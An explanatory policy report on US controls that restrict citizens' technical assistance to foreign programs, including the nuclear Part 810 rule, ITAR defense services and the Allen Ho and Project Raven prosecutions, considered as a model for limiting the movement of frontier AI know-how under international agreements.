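# Controls on citizens' technical assistance to foreign programs, applied to AI know-how

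## What is a control on technical assistance, and why consider one for AI?

A control on technical assistance is a law that forbids a group of people, usually a country's own citizens and residents, from using their skills to help certain foreign programs without government permission. Help includes advice, training and ordinary paid work, even if no document or object changes hands. The United States has such rules for nuclear work, arms, and a short list of weapons and intelligence programs. They are a small part of export control, which deals mostly with goods and technical information.

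The case for an AI version starts from proposals to limit who may build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a joint project, in which one international laboratory would have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a computation limit, with 10^24 operations as the suggested figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed halting such work everywhere. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, monitor training above 10^22, and restrict research that makes general AI more capable. The halt could later turn into a joint project, since Scher and colleagues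 list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

Either arrangement would leave many skilled people outside. Scher and colleagues put the number who can contribute to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands. A single secure laboratory would hire only some of them, and a halt would stop all of them from continuing their old work. Their skills would still be very valuable to a government that had not signed, or to a covert program (one hidden from inspectors) in a country that had. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, plans for a world in which the NATO states and China have signed while other states with less, but not negligible, capability have not. Hausenloy and colleagues address part of this problem with non-compete clauses, which would keep scientists who leave MAGIC out of similar projects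 but would not bind researchers whom MAGIC never hired.

Limits on computation would reduce the threat without removing it. Finke points out that a cap on training computation does not pause AI, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, barely above the level at which their monitoring starts.

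Researchers make those improvements with growing help from AI systems, and they often need little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip. The draft agreement would allow clusters of up to sixteen outside monitored facilities. But Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a program still needs large clusters to learn which ones are worth using. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, he expects that a program would need only computing power, and a rule about people would then lose much of its point.

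### What a person carries

Chip controls cover hardware, and controls on model weights cover the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A researcher who flies abroad with neither has exported nothing under either control. But the researcher still takes know-how, much of it never written down, such as which training recipes fail, what a healthy training run looks like in its first week, and when to give up on a run.

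People who study the security of AI labs treat know-how as valuable in its own right. The research institute RAND includes "design know-how" in what it calls algorithmic insights, alongside new techniques and methods. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) listed the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training separately from weights and chips among the things China may want to steal. Private law protects know-how poorly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may stop an employee from disclosing specific information, but they do not stop the employee from taking general skill and experience to the next employer.

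It is disputed how much AI capability people take with them when they move. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the movement of key individuals between labs as a contributing cause of some of the field's main shifts. But Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and do not depend solely on theft, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes research as the work of teams that stay together for long periods.

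### Rules about items and rules about persons

Most export controls are item-based. They apply to a thing or a piece of information, and the exporter must first work out whether it is on a list. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material (*Purpose and scope*, eCFR).

For AI, the obvious item to control is the chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that a company may need a license to ship advanced chips to a data-center operator. The warning applies when the company knows that the operator will use the chips to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or another country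 on a restricted list, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

A person-based control applies to what someone does. The nuclear example is Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on assistance to foreign nuclear activities. It requires authorization before anyone under US jurisdiction takes part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad. The department's *10 CFR Part 810*, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the 2015 revision defined assistance to include "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services". The AI example comes from the same BIS statement as the chip example. Even if no chip moves, a U.S. person may need a license to perform "any contract, service, or employment" with knowledge that it may assist the same kind of AI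 training for the same parties and purposes.

That warning rests on section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR). The section forbids U.S. persons to "support" foreign work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence activities, with different country limits for each. AI is not on the list, so the section covers help with AI only when it supports one of those activities. The section also does not apply where another department already requires a license for the activity. Its examples are Part 810, the Treasury's sanctions, and the State Department's arms rules (the ITAR), which control "defense services" to foreigners.

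The line between items and persons is blurry because the EAR count information as an item. BIS defines "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production or use of an item, and includes spoken communication. A conversation can therefore be an export. But the information has to concern a particular item, and whether it needs a license depends on what the item is and where the information is going. An experienced engineer who joins a foreign lab and decides which of several training runs to stop may never share information that meets these conditions. An article on AI model outputs in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes the EAR and the ITAR as frameworks for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". Employment fits that description poorly, but this does not matter under section 744.6, which regulates the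 employment itself.

A person-based rule has this reach, but it is difficult to apply in a different way, because a consultant has to judge what a client is building and for whom, while a chip exporter can look up the chip on a list. Such a rule therefore depends heavily on what the person knows. Section 744.6 covers services that a person knows "may assist or benefit" a forbidden use, and BIS adds that exporters may not blind themselves to the facts to avoid needing a license.

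### Licenses, U.S. persons and deemed exports

A license is government permission for an act that the law otherwise forbids; Part 810 calls it an authorization. A licensing rule is formally less strict than a ban, but the difference can be small in practice. Under section 744.6, for example, officials apply a presumption of denial when they review applications to support foreign military intelligence.

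"U.S. person" broadly means a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or other protected individual, or a US company. The details vary between rules, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns that they can vary even within one set of regulations. For section 744.6, BIS also includes "any person in the United States", so a Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco is a U.S. person under that section, but only while in the country. The arms rules have no such category. Their definition, in CustomsMobile's *U.S. person*, covers permanent residents, protected individuals (a statutory class that includes citizens), government bodies, and entities incorporated to do business in the country.

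The United States also has a long-standing export rule about what people learn, which differs from an assistance control, though readers new to the subject often confuse the two. The rule covers deemed exports, which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. Congress included such releases in the definition of "export", which Justia's *Definitions* (2019) reproduces. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the law treats the release as an export to the recipient's country of nationality, so an employer may need a license just as if it had mailed the plans there. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual.

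Someone who has held more than one nationality can be treated differently under the EAR and the ITAR. The EAR go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to Boston College, while the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residence. An engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship to become a Canadian would count as Canadian under the EAR, and as both Iranian and Canadian under the ITAR.

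This rule affects AI labs inside their own offices. A Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent describes a safety test of whether a new model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The model's answers could release controlled information to the employee running the test, and the lab may need a license if that employee is a foreign national.

The deemed-export rule regulates the holder of a technology when it releases that technology to a foreign person in the United States. Suppose a US citizen and a Chinese citizen on a work visa work side by side at a lab in California. The lab may need a license to show the Chinese engineer a controlled design, but it doesn't need one to show the American. If the American then leaves for a job at a lab abroad, the deemed-export rule does not apply to the move. The ordinary export rules would still forbid the American to share the controlled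 design without a license, if one is required, but they would not forbid the job. An assistance rule can forbid the job itself, because it applies to the work citizens do abroad.

International law lets a state make rules for everyone on its territory and, under the nationality principle, for its own nationals wherever they live. US sanctions on Cuba explicitly use this principle in their definition of a *person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, which begins with "any individual, wherever located, who is a citizen or resident". Arresting a person abroad is much harder than making a rule that applies to them.

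### Four people

Four imaginary people help to show where such rules take hold and where they slip.

A is a US citizen who takes a job at a foreign AI lab and moves there. A brings no files or hardware, but gives the lab ongoing labor and judgment, so this is the clearest case of assistance and the one that item-based controls handle worst.

B is a US citizen who advises the same lab by video call from a third country. The advice may be worth as much as A's, but B never enters the lab's country and does none of the work in the United States. An investigator may have little to find beyond the lab's payments and the calls.

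C is a US citizen who publishes a paper on a training method and then answers questions about it, including some from the foreign lab's engineers. BIS and the Department of Energy both exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and the Department of Energy also exempts publicly available information. The paper therefore appears to be exempt under either agency's rules. The answers are harder to classify, because a reply that clarifies an equation adds little to the paper, while a month of messages adapting the method to one lab's machines is close to what B does for a fee.

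D is a foreign national who learned the craft at a US lab on a temporary visa and then goes home. While D was in California, the deemed-export rule treated D as a foreign person and limited what the lab could show D without a license. Section 744.6 treated D as a U.S. person and limited whom D could help. D stops being a U.S. person after going home. D may know as much as A, but a US rule on citizens abroad does not apply to D.

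## How does the US nuclear rule bind people who help foreign programs?

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful for any person to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States. Such work is lawful only if a formal agreement for nuclear cooperation with the other country specifically authorizes it, or if the Secretary of Energy authorizes it after finding that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Part 810 contains the regulations for the Secretary's authorizations.

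Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up more than 0.711 percent by weight. Natural uranium contains about that share, so any enriched uranium counts. States make nuclear weapons from these materials, but the ban also covers civilian work. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that commercial power reactors fall within the rule because plutonium forms in their spent fuel. Under the rule, an American who helps a foreign utility build an ordinary nuclear power station is therefore helping to produce special nuclear material.

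Until 2004 the ban mentioned only production. Congress then added development, which Part 810 defines as all phases before production, including design research and prototype testing. The ban now also covers advice on a reactor that is still only a design.

### Who must comply, and for what work

Part 810 applies to everyone subject to US jurisdiction, wherever the work takes place. Most of its current text comes from the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first full revision since 1986. The department replaced "U.S. persons" with the broader "persons", giving as examples a US citizen, a foreign national, and the foreign subsidiary of a US company. The term also includes companies and universities. A company is also responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees to the extent it controls what they do.

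If the foreign lab in the earlier examples were a reactor company, the rule would cover A, who moves there, and B, who advises it by video from a third country. It could also cover D, the foreign national, while D is working in the United States.

Part 810 defines assistance to include skills, training, working knowledge, consulting and "any other assistance as determined by the Secretary". Assistance may involve technical data, but it doesn't have to. Part 810 defines "technology" as either technical data or assistance, whereas the EAR defines it as information. An engineer's practical skill therefore counts as technology under Part 810 if a listed kind of nuclear work requires it, and officials do not have to identify a particular fact that passed from one person to another.

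Such a broad definition is usable largely because the rule applies it only to listed nuclear work. The list covers uranium conversion and purification, fuel fabrication, enrichment, reactors, heavy water (used in some reactors that can produce plutonium), and reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel. It leaves out mining and milling, fusion reactors as such, and medical isotope production when the process involves no special nuclear material.

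For reactors, the department defines the rule's scope by equipment. The rule covers work on components inside the reactor vessel or attached directly to it, on the equipment that controls the power level, and on components that normally touch the primary coolant. It does not cover switchyards or diesel generators. In pressurized water reactors, a common type of plant, the rule covers the steam generator. In boiling water reactors, another common type, it does not cover the turbine generator, even though that machine runs on steam from the primary coolant loop, because it stands outside the reactor containment. An engineer can often tell whether a job needs permission from the equipment involved.

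However, the rule covers many kinds of work on that equipment. "Use" of a reactor includes operating, installing, maintaining and repairing it, and any one of these is enough, according to the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016). Training someone to repair a covered component abroad is assistance even if the trainer knows nothing about designing one.

Part 810 also has its own deemed-export rule, which applies when an employer gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States. Hiring the engineer is not enough to trigger it. The department considers every citizenship and permanent residence the engineer currently holds, but generally disregards a citizenship the engineer has formally renounced. Under the ITAR, by contrast, a former citizenship still counts.

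When an employer needs specific permission to share technology with a foreign engineer, the application must include a statement signed by the engineer. The engineer promises not to disclose the employer's technology without the department's approval, and never to use it for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after leaving the job. This partly addresses the problem of D, who learns a craft in the United States and takes it home. But the promise concerns the employer's technology and does not forbid D from working for a foreign program. It would also be difficult to enforce abroad.

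### General and specific authorization

A general authorization is a standing permission that requires no application, but anyone who relies on it must report to the department within 30 days of starting. The report must include the parties' names and citizenship, a description of the work, and an assurance that the recipient has agreed to restrictions on passing the technology to others. Employees do not have to file their own reports if their employer must file one.

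General authorization depends mainly on the destination. Before 2015 the Department of Energy listed the countries for which people needed specific permission. It now lists the countries for which they usually don't, so any country it has not considered is restricted by default. The department bases the list partly on whether a country has an agreement for cooperation with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. It also considers the country's nonproliferation record and the size of its nuclear trade with the United States. The 2015 list omitted China, India and Russia.

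The restriction also applies to help sent through an intermediary. If a company in Canada, which is on the list, asks an American firm for reactor technology, the American firm must find out where the reactor will be. If it will be in an unlisted country, the firm needs specific authorization.

Regardless of the destination list, even when the recipient is in Britain or Japan, people need specific authorization for the most sensitive work: enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production, making fuel that contains plutonium, and reactors designed mainly to produce plutonium or uranium-233.

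| Kind of help | Listed country | Unlisted country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work on power reactors and their fuel | General authorization, with a report | Specific authorization |
| Operational safety at an existing civilian reactor under international safeguards | General authorization, with a report | Advance notice and the department's written approval |
| Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water, plutonium fuel, production reactors | Specific authorization | Specific authorization |
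| Work that the person knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help with a nuclear explosive | No authorization covers it | No authorization covers it |

The rule restricts safety work less because an accident abroad harms people whatever their government's relations with the United States. An engineer who wants to help an existing reactor in an unlisted country run more safely notifies the department, which aims to answer within 45 days. The country must have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or an equivalent voluntary offer, so that inspectors can check its civilian nuclear material. China has made such an offer, so American engineers can teach a Chinese plant's staff how to estimate the risk of an accident, but they need specific authorization to teach design principles or how to redesign the plant. In a radiological emergency, work can begin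 if the department does not object within 48 hours of receiving notice.

### How the government decides

A person who needs specific authorization writes to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs Part 810. The letter identifies the applicant, the recipient, the facility, the work and its approximate value. An official there checks that the application is complete, gets an independent technical review from one of the department's laboratories, and drafts a recommendation to approve or refuse.

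The recommendation then goes to four other agencies. The State Department must concur, so it has a veto. The Secretary of Energy must also consult the Departments of Commerce and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but does not need their agreement. Congress has also required the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence on transfers of civil nuclear technology to certain "covered" foreign countries. When officials think such a country might divert a technology to its military, the Department of Energy must also normally notify congressional committees at least 14 days before it approves a transfer.

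Part 810 lists the factors the Secretary must weigh. Some concern the country, such as whether it has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Others concern the help itself, including how much it would add to what the country can already do and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. For enrichment projects, the recipient also may not produce uranium enriched above 20 percent and must accept the equipment on terms that prevent it from copying the plant.

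The approval process has no fixed length. The other agencies are supposed to respond within 30 days, but the State Department must also obtain written assurances from the foreign government, except when the recipient is a foreign employee in a deemed-export case. The department describes the timing of those assurances as unpredictable and outside American control. Approval can therefore take much longer than 30 days, and the applicant is not allowed to start until it is granted.

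The process has long drawn complaints. In 1978 Congress required the Department of Energy to adopt orderly procedures with explicit deadlines for the agencies it consults. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* describes the 2015 revision as a response to long-standing industry concerns and to a 2014 Government Accountability Office report on improving the department's export controls. Small firms told the department that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help, though later ones took much less.

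Recent changes have mostly made the rule more permissive, without changing its definition of assistance. A 2024 law required the Department of Energy to consider grounds other than a 123 agreement for adding a country to its list, and to review the list at least every five years. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore in November 2025, without widening the range of controlled activities. In June 2026 the department announced the addition of Thailand, which brought the list to 51 destinations, and linked the change to a presidential order to promote nuclear exports.

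### What public knowledge leaves under control

Part 810 covers only unclassified assistance. Separate law covers classified nuclear information, some of which is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. Part 810's exemptions for public information and fundamental research let scientists teach and publish, but they protect less of an expert's work than they might seem to.

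Suppose an American company plans a seminar for a foreign customer and will use only documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public databases. The department says the documents are exempt, but an interpretation or analysis of them may fall under the rule if it is not itself public. A consultant's value often lies in that kind of analysis, such as knowing which of a hundred published reports applies to the client's problem. Under the nuclear rule, C's private answers to the foreign lab's engineers might need permission if those answers analyzed the published paper.

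The rule exempts research that the scientists will be free to publish. University work for a corporation is exempt if the university may publish the results, but not if the corporation can first remove whatever it wants to keep as a trade secret. A project can therefore gain or lose its exemption when its sponsor changes the contract, even if the scientists' daily work stays the same.

The department applies similar reasoning to sales talks. A nondisclosure agreement can be a sign that a discussion includes controlled technical information, but one that protects only prices or customer lists is not. A visitor of any citizenship may tour a working reactor if the tour shows only what any member of the public could see.

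### Penalties

A person who willfully violates section 57b, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. If the person intended to injure the United States or to aid a foreign nation, the maximum rises to life imprisonment, a $20,000 fine, or both. The higher maximum could matter a great deal in assistance cases, because a person who works for a foreign state program may well intend to aid that state.

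A defense law for fiscal year 2019 clarified that the Department of Energy could impose civil penalties, which do not require a criminal trial, for breaches of section 57b. The department proposed procedures for these penalties in October 2019, and the Secretary signed the final version in December 2022, according to its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2023). The civil provision does not require a willful violation, so the department can fine a careless company that prosecutors would be unlikely to convict.

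The maximum civil penalty was $112,131 in 2022. The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised it to $127,973 per violation for 2025, where it remains. White House budget director Vought told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) to keep their 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for an increase.

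Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so unauthorized help that lasted a year could in theory bring a fine of about $46.7 million. The department considers the seriousness of the violation, the violator's ability to pay, and whether the violator came forward. It encourages people to report their own violations within 30 days of discovery. Anyone it fines can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the official who makes the final decision may reduce the penalty but not increase it.

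### The Allen Ho case

The best-known prosecution for this kind of help is that of Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a Taiwan-born nuclear engineer and naturalized US citizen. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* gives the government's account. Ho consulted for China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-controlled firm and China's largest nuclear power company. He also owned Energy Technology International, which was incorporated in Delaware.

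From 1997 to April 2016, Ho conspired with others to help the Chinese company without the authorization required for work for China. On the company's instructions, he found, recruited and signed contracts with experts in the American civil nuclear industry. He and the company arranged the experts' travel to China and paid them for their services. The experts were based in the United States, so much of the recruiting and contracting took place within reach of American investigators.

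The projects were civilian. Ho sought help with a small modular reactor, an advanced fuel assembly, a system of detectors inside the reactor core, and checks on computer codes that model reactors. The Chinese company wanted to design and make certain reactor components sooner and spend less on its own research. Even without secret documents, experienced people can save a client from working through problems that others have already solved.

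A grand jury indicted Ho, his company and the Chinese company in April 2016. In January 2017 Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material outside the United States without the department's authorization. That charge did not require prosecutors to prove theft or a weapons program. The court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and one year of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $20,000.

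When it announced the sentence, the Justice Department did not explain how the scheme was discovered. The investigators included the FBI, the National Nuclear Security Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, and the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that runs nuclear plants. An inspector general mainly investigates an agency's own staff and contracts, so the inquiry probably involved people who worked for the utility.

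Prosecutions like this are rare, which could mean that most people comply or that most violations go unnoticed. The Ho case gives some support to the second explanation, because the conduct went on for about nineteen years before the indictment, in an industry that the government supervises closely. The case is weak evidence that the government can enforce the rule against people working abroad, because Ho had a Delaware company and a network of experts in the United States. An American engineer who moved to China alone and worked there on a salary would leave far less evidence in the United States.

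### Why the rule is workable

Part 810 is workable mostly because of the industry it covers, which is small and specialized. When the department circulated its revised proposal in 2013, only 26 organizations and individuals sent written comments, and the department can still train much of the industry at an annual conference. Most nuclear engineers work for utilities, reactor vendors, laboratories or universities, and the operators of American plants already hold licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These employers have compliance staff and much to lose, so the department can make them responsible for reporting and seldom has to deal with individual engineers. The arrangement is weakest for people like Ho, who work through their own small firms.

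The rule also depends on a physical product. A foreign nuclear program needs uranium, large facilities and specialized equipment, and officials can usually tell whether a component is controlled. Where inspectors have access, they can measure the nuclear material and compare it with what the plant's operator has declared. A rule for AI know-how would have no comparable material to measure, although large computing clusters might partly substitute for it.

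Finally, the department can rely on promises from other governments. Agreements for cooperation help it decide which countries need close review. Before the department grants a specific authorization, the receiving government normally gives written assurances about how it will use the technology. These promises let the United States permit a great deal of trade while concentrating on the cases that worry it. They are much less useful against a government that is hiding its program, because it can break its assurances or recruit an engineer without seeking US authorization.

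## How do US arms rules control a person's skills?

While Part 810 covers a single industry, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control help with almost everything the United States treats as a weapon or as specialized military or intelligence equipment. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act.

The rules start from the U.S. Munitions List, which describes weapons, military aircraft, spying equipment and many other items in numbered categories. Each listed item is a "defense article", and so is the related "technical data", such as blueprints or repair instructions. The State Department decides what to list mainly by whether an item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

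The definition in eCFR's *Defense service* has three parts. The broadest covers helping or training a foreign person to do almost anything with a defense article, from designing and building it to repairing, operating or destroying it. An American mechanic who services a foreign air force's fighter jets provides a defense service, and so does an engineer who helps a foreign company design its own missile. Another part covers giving a foreign person controlled technical data, even without further help. The third covers military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction and military advice. This part applies even when no listed weapon is involved, which matters in cases like that of Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots.

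When the State Department edits an entry on the US Munitions List, it changes who needs permission. A 2026 rule in the Federal Register removed certain aircraft with added survivability equipment from one entry. Helping a foreign person maintain, repair or operate an aircraft under that entry is a defense service, so the edit affected mechanics and instructors as well as aircraft sellers.

### Help that uses only public facts

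The ITAR's controls on technical data don't cover public information (eCFR), so anyone may send a published textbook on rocket engines to a foreign missile company. But an American engineer who helps the company's designers apply the textbook needs the State Department's approval. Section 124.1, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, requires approval for a defense service even if "all the information relied upon" is in the public domain.

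This is the ITAR's most important feature for know-how, because a rule limited to secret information would not cover an expert's judgment about published work.

Part 810 is more lenient than the ITAR. It exempts an American company's seminar for a foreign nuclear customer if the company presents only public material. Under the ITAR, the company would need the State Department's approval for a seminar that helped a foreign customer design a missile, even if all the material was public. This makes the ITAR easier for officials to apply, because they don't have to work out which parts of a conversation were already public, but it also means that experts cannot protect themselves by using only published material.

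### Approval and penalties

An American who wants to provide a defense service normally sends the State Department a proposed contract with the foreign client. For advice and training, this is usually a technical assistance agreement, which cannot take effect until the department approves it in writing. The agreement must describe the defense article and the assistance, including any design and manufacturing know-how, and specify how long it will last. It must also bar the client from passing the service to another foreign person without authorization.

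For especially sensitive equipment, the client signs a certificate about use and onward transfer, and the State Department can ask the client's government to sign as well. If the agreement involves manufacturing such equipment abroad, the department must also notify Congress. Except in an emergency, it then waits before approving the agreement, for at least 15 days if the agreement is with a NATO country or one of a few other allies, and at least 30 days otherwise.

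Employees can work under their employer's agreement. An engineer who moves to another company loses that permission, even if the new job involves the same work for the same customer.

The rules exempt some kinds of help. An American may teach a foreign customer the basic operation and maintenance of equipment that was lawfully exported to that customer. A wider maintenance exemption covers NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden. A provision dating from 1984 also exempts the service of Americans drafted into another country's regular forces. A dual citizen can therefore complete compulsory military service abroad without State Department approval, but the exemption does not cover volunteers.

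Under the Arms Export Control Act, a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. State can also impose civil penalties and bar ("debar") violators from taking part in any transaction under the ITAR. Debarment generally lasts three years, but even then it continues until State approves an application for reinstatement.

### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking operation that Americans ran for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, admitted under oath to the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). All three had served in the US military and held security clearances. Baier and Adams had also worked in US intelligence.

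The project began legally, under agreements that the U.S. Department of State had approved. From about 2009, a US company provided cyber services to a UAE government agency, including training and operational support. The department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) identifies the company as CyberPoint. CyberPoint's last agreement, signed in 2014, prohibited the parties from targeting Americans and required a US agency to review any presentation about hacking before the company released it.

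In late 2015 the UAE began moving the work to a local competitor, DarkMatter. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it offered CyberPoint's managers more money. Baier, Adams and Gericke accepted. In January 2016 they were working for the same government in the same building and on the same terminals, but without American approval.

The three had received periodic training on the ITAR while at CyberPoint. The company and its lawyers then told them, orally and in writing, that they would need their own authorization to continue at DarkMatter. None of them applied for one or sought a second legal opinion. During the handover they also kept using CyberPoint's restricted information, despite protests from some of its employees.

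At DarkMatter, the Americans and their colleagues built KARMA and KARMA 2, two systems for breaking into smartphones. Each started with an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that DarkMatter bought from an American company. DarkMatter paid about $750,000 for the first and more than $1.3 million for a package that included the second. The second seller told Baier that its exploit was "EAR99", a label for items that the Commerce Department controls only lightly.

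The exploits could open a phone, but they did not collect its contents or hide who had sent the attack. DarkMatter's team combined them with other malicious software, built a control screen for operators, and set up anonymous routes for copying out messages and passwords. The two finished systems required no action by the phone's owner, and DarkMatter's staff used them in thousands of operations. KARMA 2 succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until the manufacturer updated the phone's software.

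In August 2019 the State Department gave the FBI its opinion that the Americans' work on KARMA was a defense service. The Munitions List includes electronic systems "specially designed for intelligence purposes", and the department concluded that both versions of KARMA fit that description. The Americans had helped foreign persons design, modify, test, maintain and operate these systems. It did not matter that the team had assembled them in the UAE, or that the seller described one main component as lightly controlled.

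State's case against Baier also shows that the rule can cover managers. He advised DarkMatter's executives, took assignments from UAE officials, and supervised the development and use of hacking tools. State charged him with providing defense services to DarkMatter as well as to the UAE government. An American can therefore provide a defense service by working for a foreign employer, even without working as an independent consultant.

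The State Department's opinion covered only the work on KARMA and KARMA 2. The team also sent deceptive emails and guessed passwords, but the admitted facts do not identify those activities as defense services. Prosecutors brought a separate conspiracy charge under the computer-fraud laws. The men's hacking skill came under the ITAR because they used it on a system that matched an entry on the list.

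### The settlement

The case ended in September 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed charges but agreed to drop them if the defendants kept their promises for three years. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. According to the agreement, each man had earned at least that much from the work after US federal income tax. The payments therefore took away roughly what the men had gained and added little or no punishment.

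Gericke gave up his US citizenship in February 2017, but his payment was based on earnings through November 2018, so he could not keep what he earned after giving it up.

The men also had to leave any jobs connected with the UAE's security services, cooperate with the FBI, and disclose their tax returns and assets. During the three years they needed approval for any paid work involving hacking, including conference talks and book deals, and they could not provide defense services. They agreed never to seek another US security clearance or work again for the UAE's military, intelligence or police. Any of them who takes such a UAE job after the three years owes the US government all the pay from it.

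An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says this was the first time the Justice Department had charged hacking as an ITAR violation. It also calls a deferred prosecution agreement "extraordinarily lenient". The State Department later debarred Baier for three years in a separate civil settlement with no fine, although the maximum at the time was $1,272,251 per violation. The department noted that it would have refused permission for some of what he did.

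Prosecutors had unusually good evidence that the men knew they needed permission. The men had worked for years under an agreement approved by the State Department, and a company lawyer had explained what would happen if they left. A researcher who had never worked in a controlled industry could more plausibly claim not to have known, which would make a willful violation harder to prove.

### Limits on former intelligence staff

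Six months after the settlement, in March 2022, Congress restricted the jobs that former intelligence staff can take with foreign governments. It added permanent bans that December. The current law, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, applies to people in positions that their agencies have designated as especially sensitive. For 30 months after leaving, they may not do national security, intelligence, military or internal security work for any foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

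The head of the person's former agency can waive either ban for up to five years at a time. Former staff must report any such job when they accept it and every year afterward. Anyone who breaks the employment ban or deliberately fails to report can be imprisoned for up to five years.

These limits depend on a person's former job, so officials do not need to match the new work to a listed weapon. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* describes the concern as foreign governments gaining access to former employees' "experience and expertise". The law also covers contractors in designated positions, who could include an AI company's employees if they work for an intelligence agency. It does not cover an AI researcher who has never held such a position.

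The law might not have stopped Project Raven. Gericke had never worked in US intelligence. Baier and Adams had joined CyberPoint by 2012, more than 30 months before they moved to DarkMatter, and the UAE is not on the permanent list. But their work at CyberPoint also served a foreign government, so they might have needed waivers for it, and the 30-month period pauses while a waiver is in force. The annual reports could at least have alerted officials to the move.

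### The 2024 proposal

Some valuable help to foreign spies and soldiers does not involve a listed item. For example, a former American analyst might use only a whiteboard to teach a foreign agency how to organize its intelligence reports. In July 2024 the State Department proposed in the Federal Register to control more help of this kind, alongside a matching proposal from the Commerce Department.

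The proposal would add two kinds of service to the Munitions List. One is paid assistance that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities". The other is assistance with organizing foreign military or paramilitary forces, planning or leading their operations, or improving their capabilities through training and advice. The recipient of either kind would have to be a foreign government, unit or force, or someone acting as its proxy or agent. Neither service would have to involve a defense article.

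The State Department called the design "catch and release". Each entry first covers a broad range of help and then exempts specific activities. Both entries exempt medical, translation, financial, legal and administrative services, as well as service by draftees. The intelligence entry also exempts ordinary business computing, so an American company could run a foreign spy agency's email system without needing permission under that entry.

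Both entries exempt training and advice that consist "entirely" of general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A lecturer could explain basic statistics to a foreign intelligence service without approval. A specialist who showed the service how to apply an advanced technique to its own files, even a published one, would probably need approval because the help would go beyond general principles.

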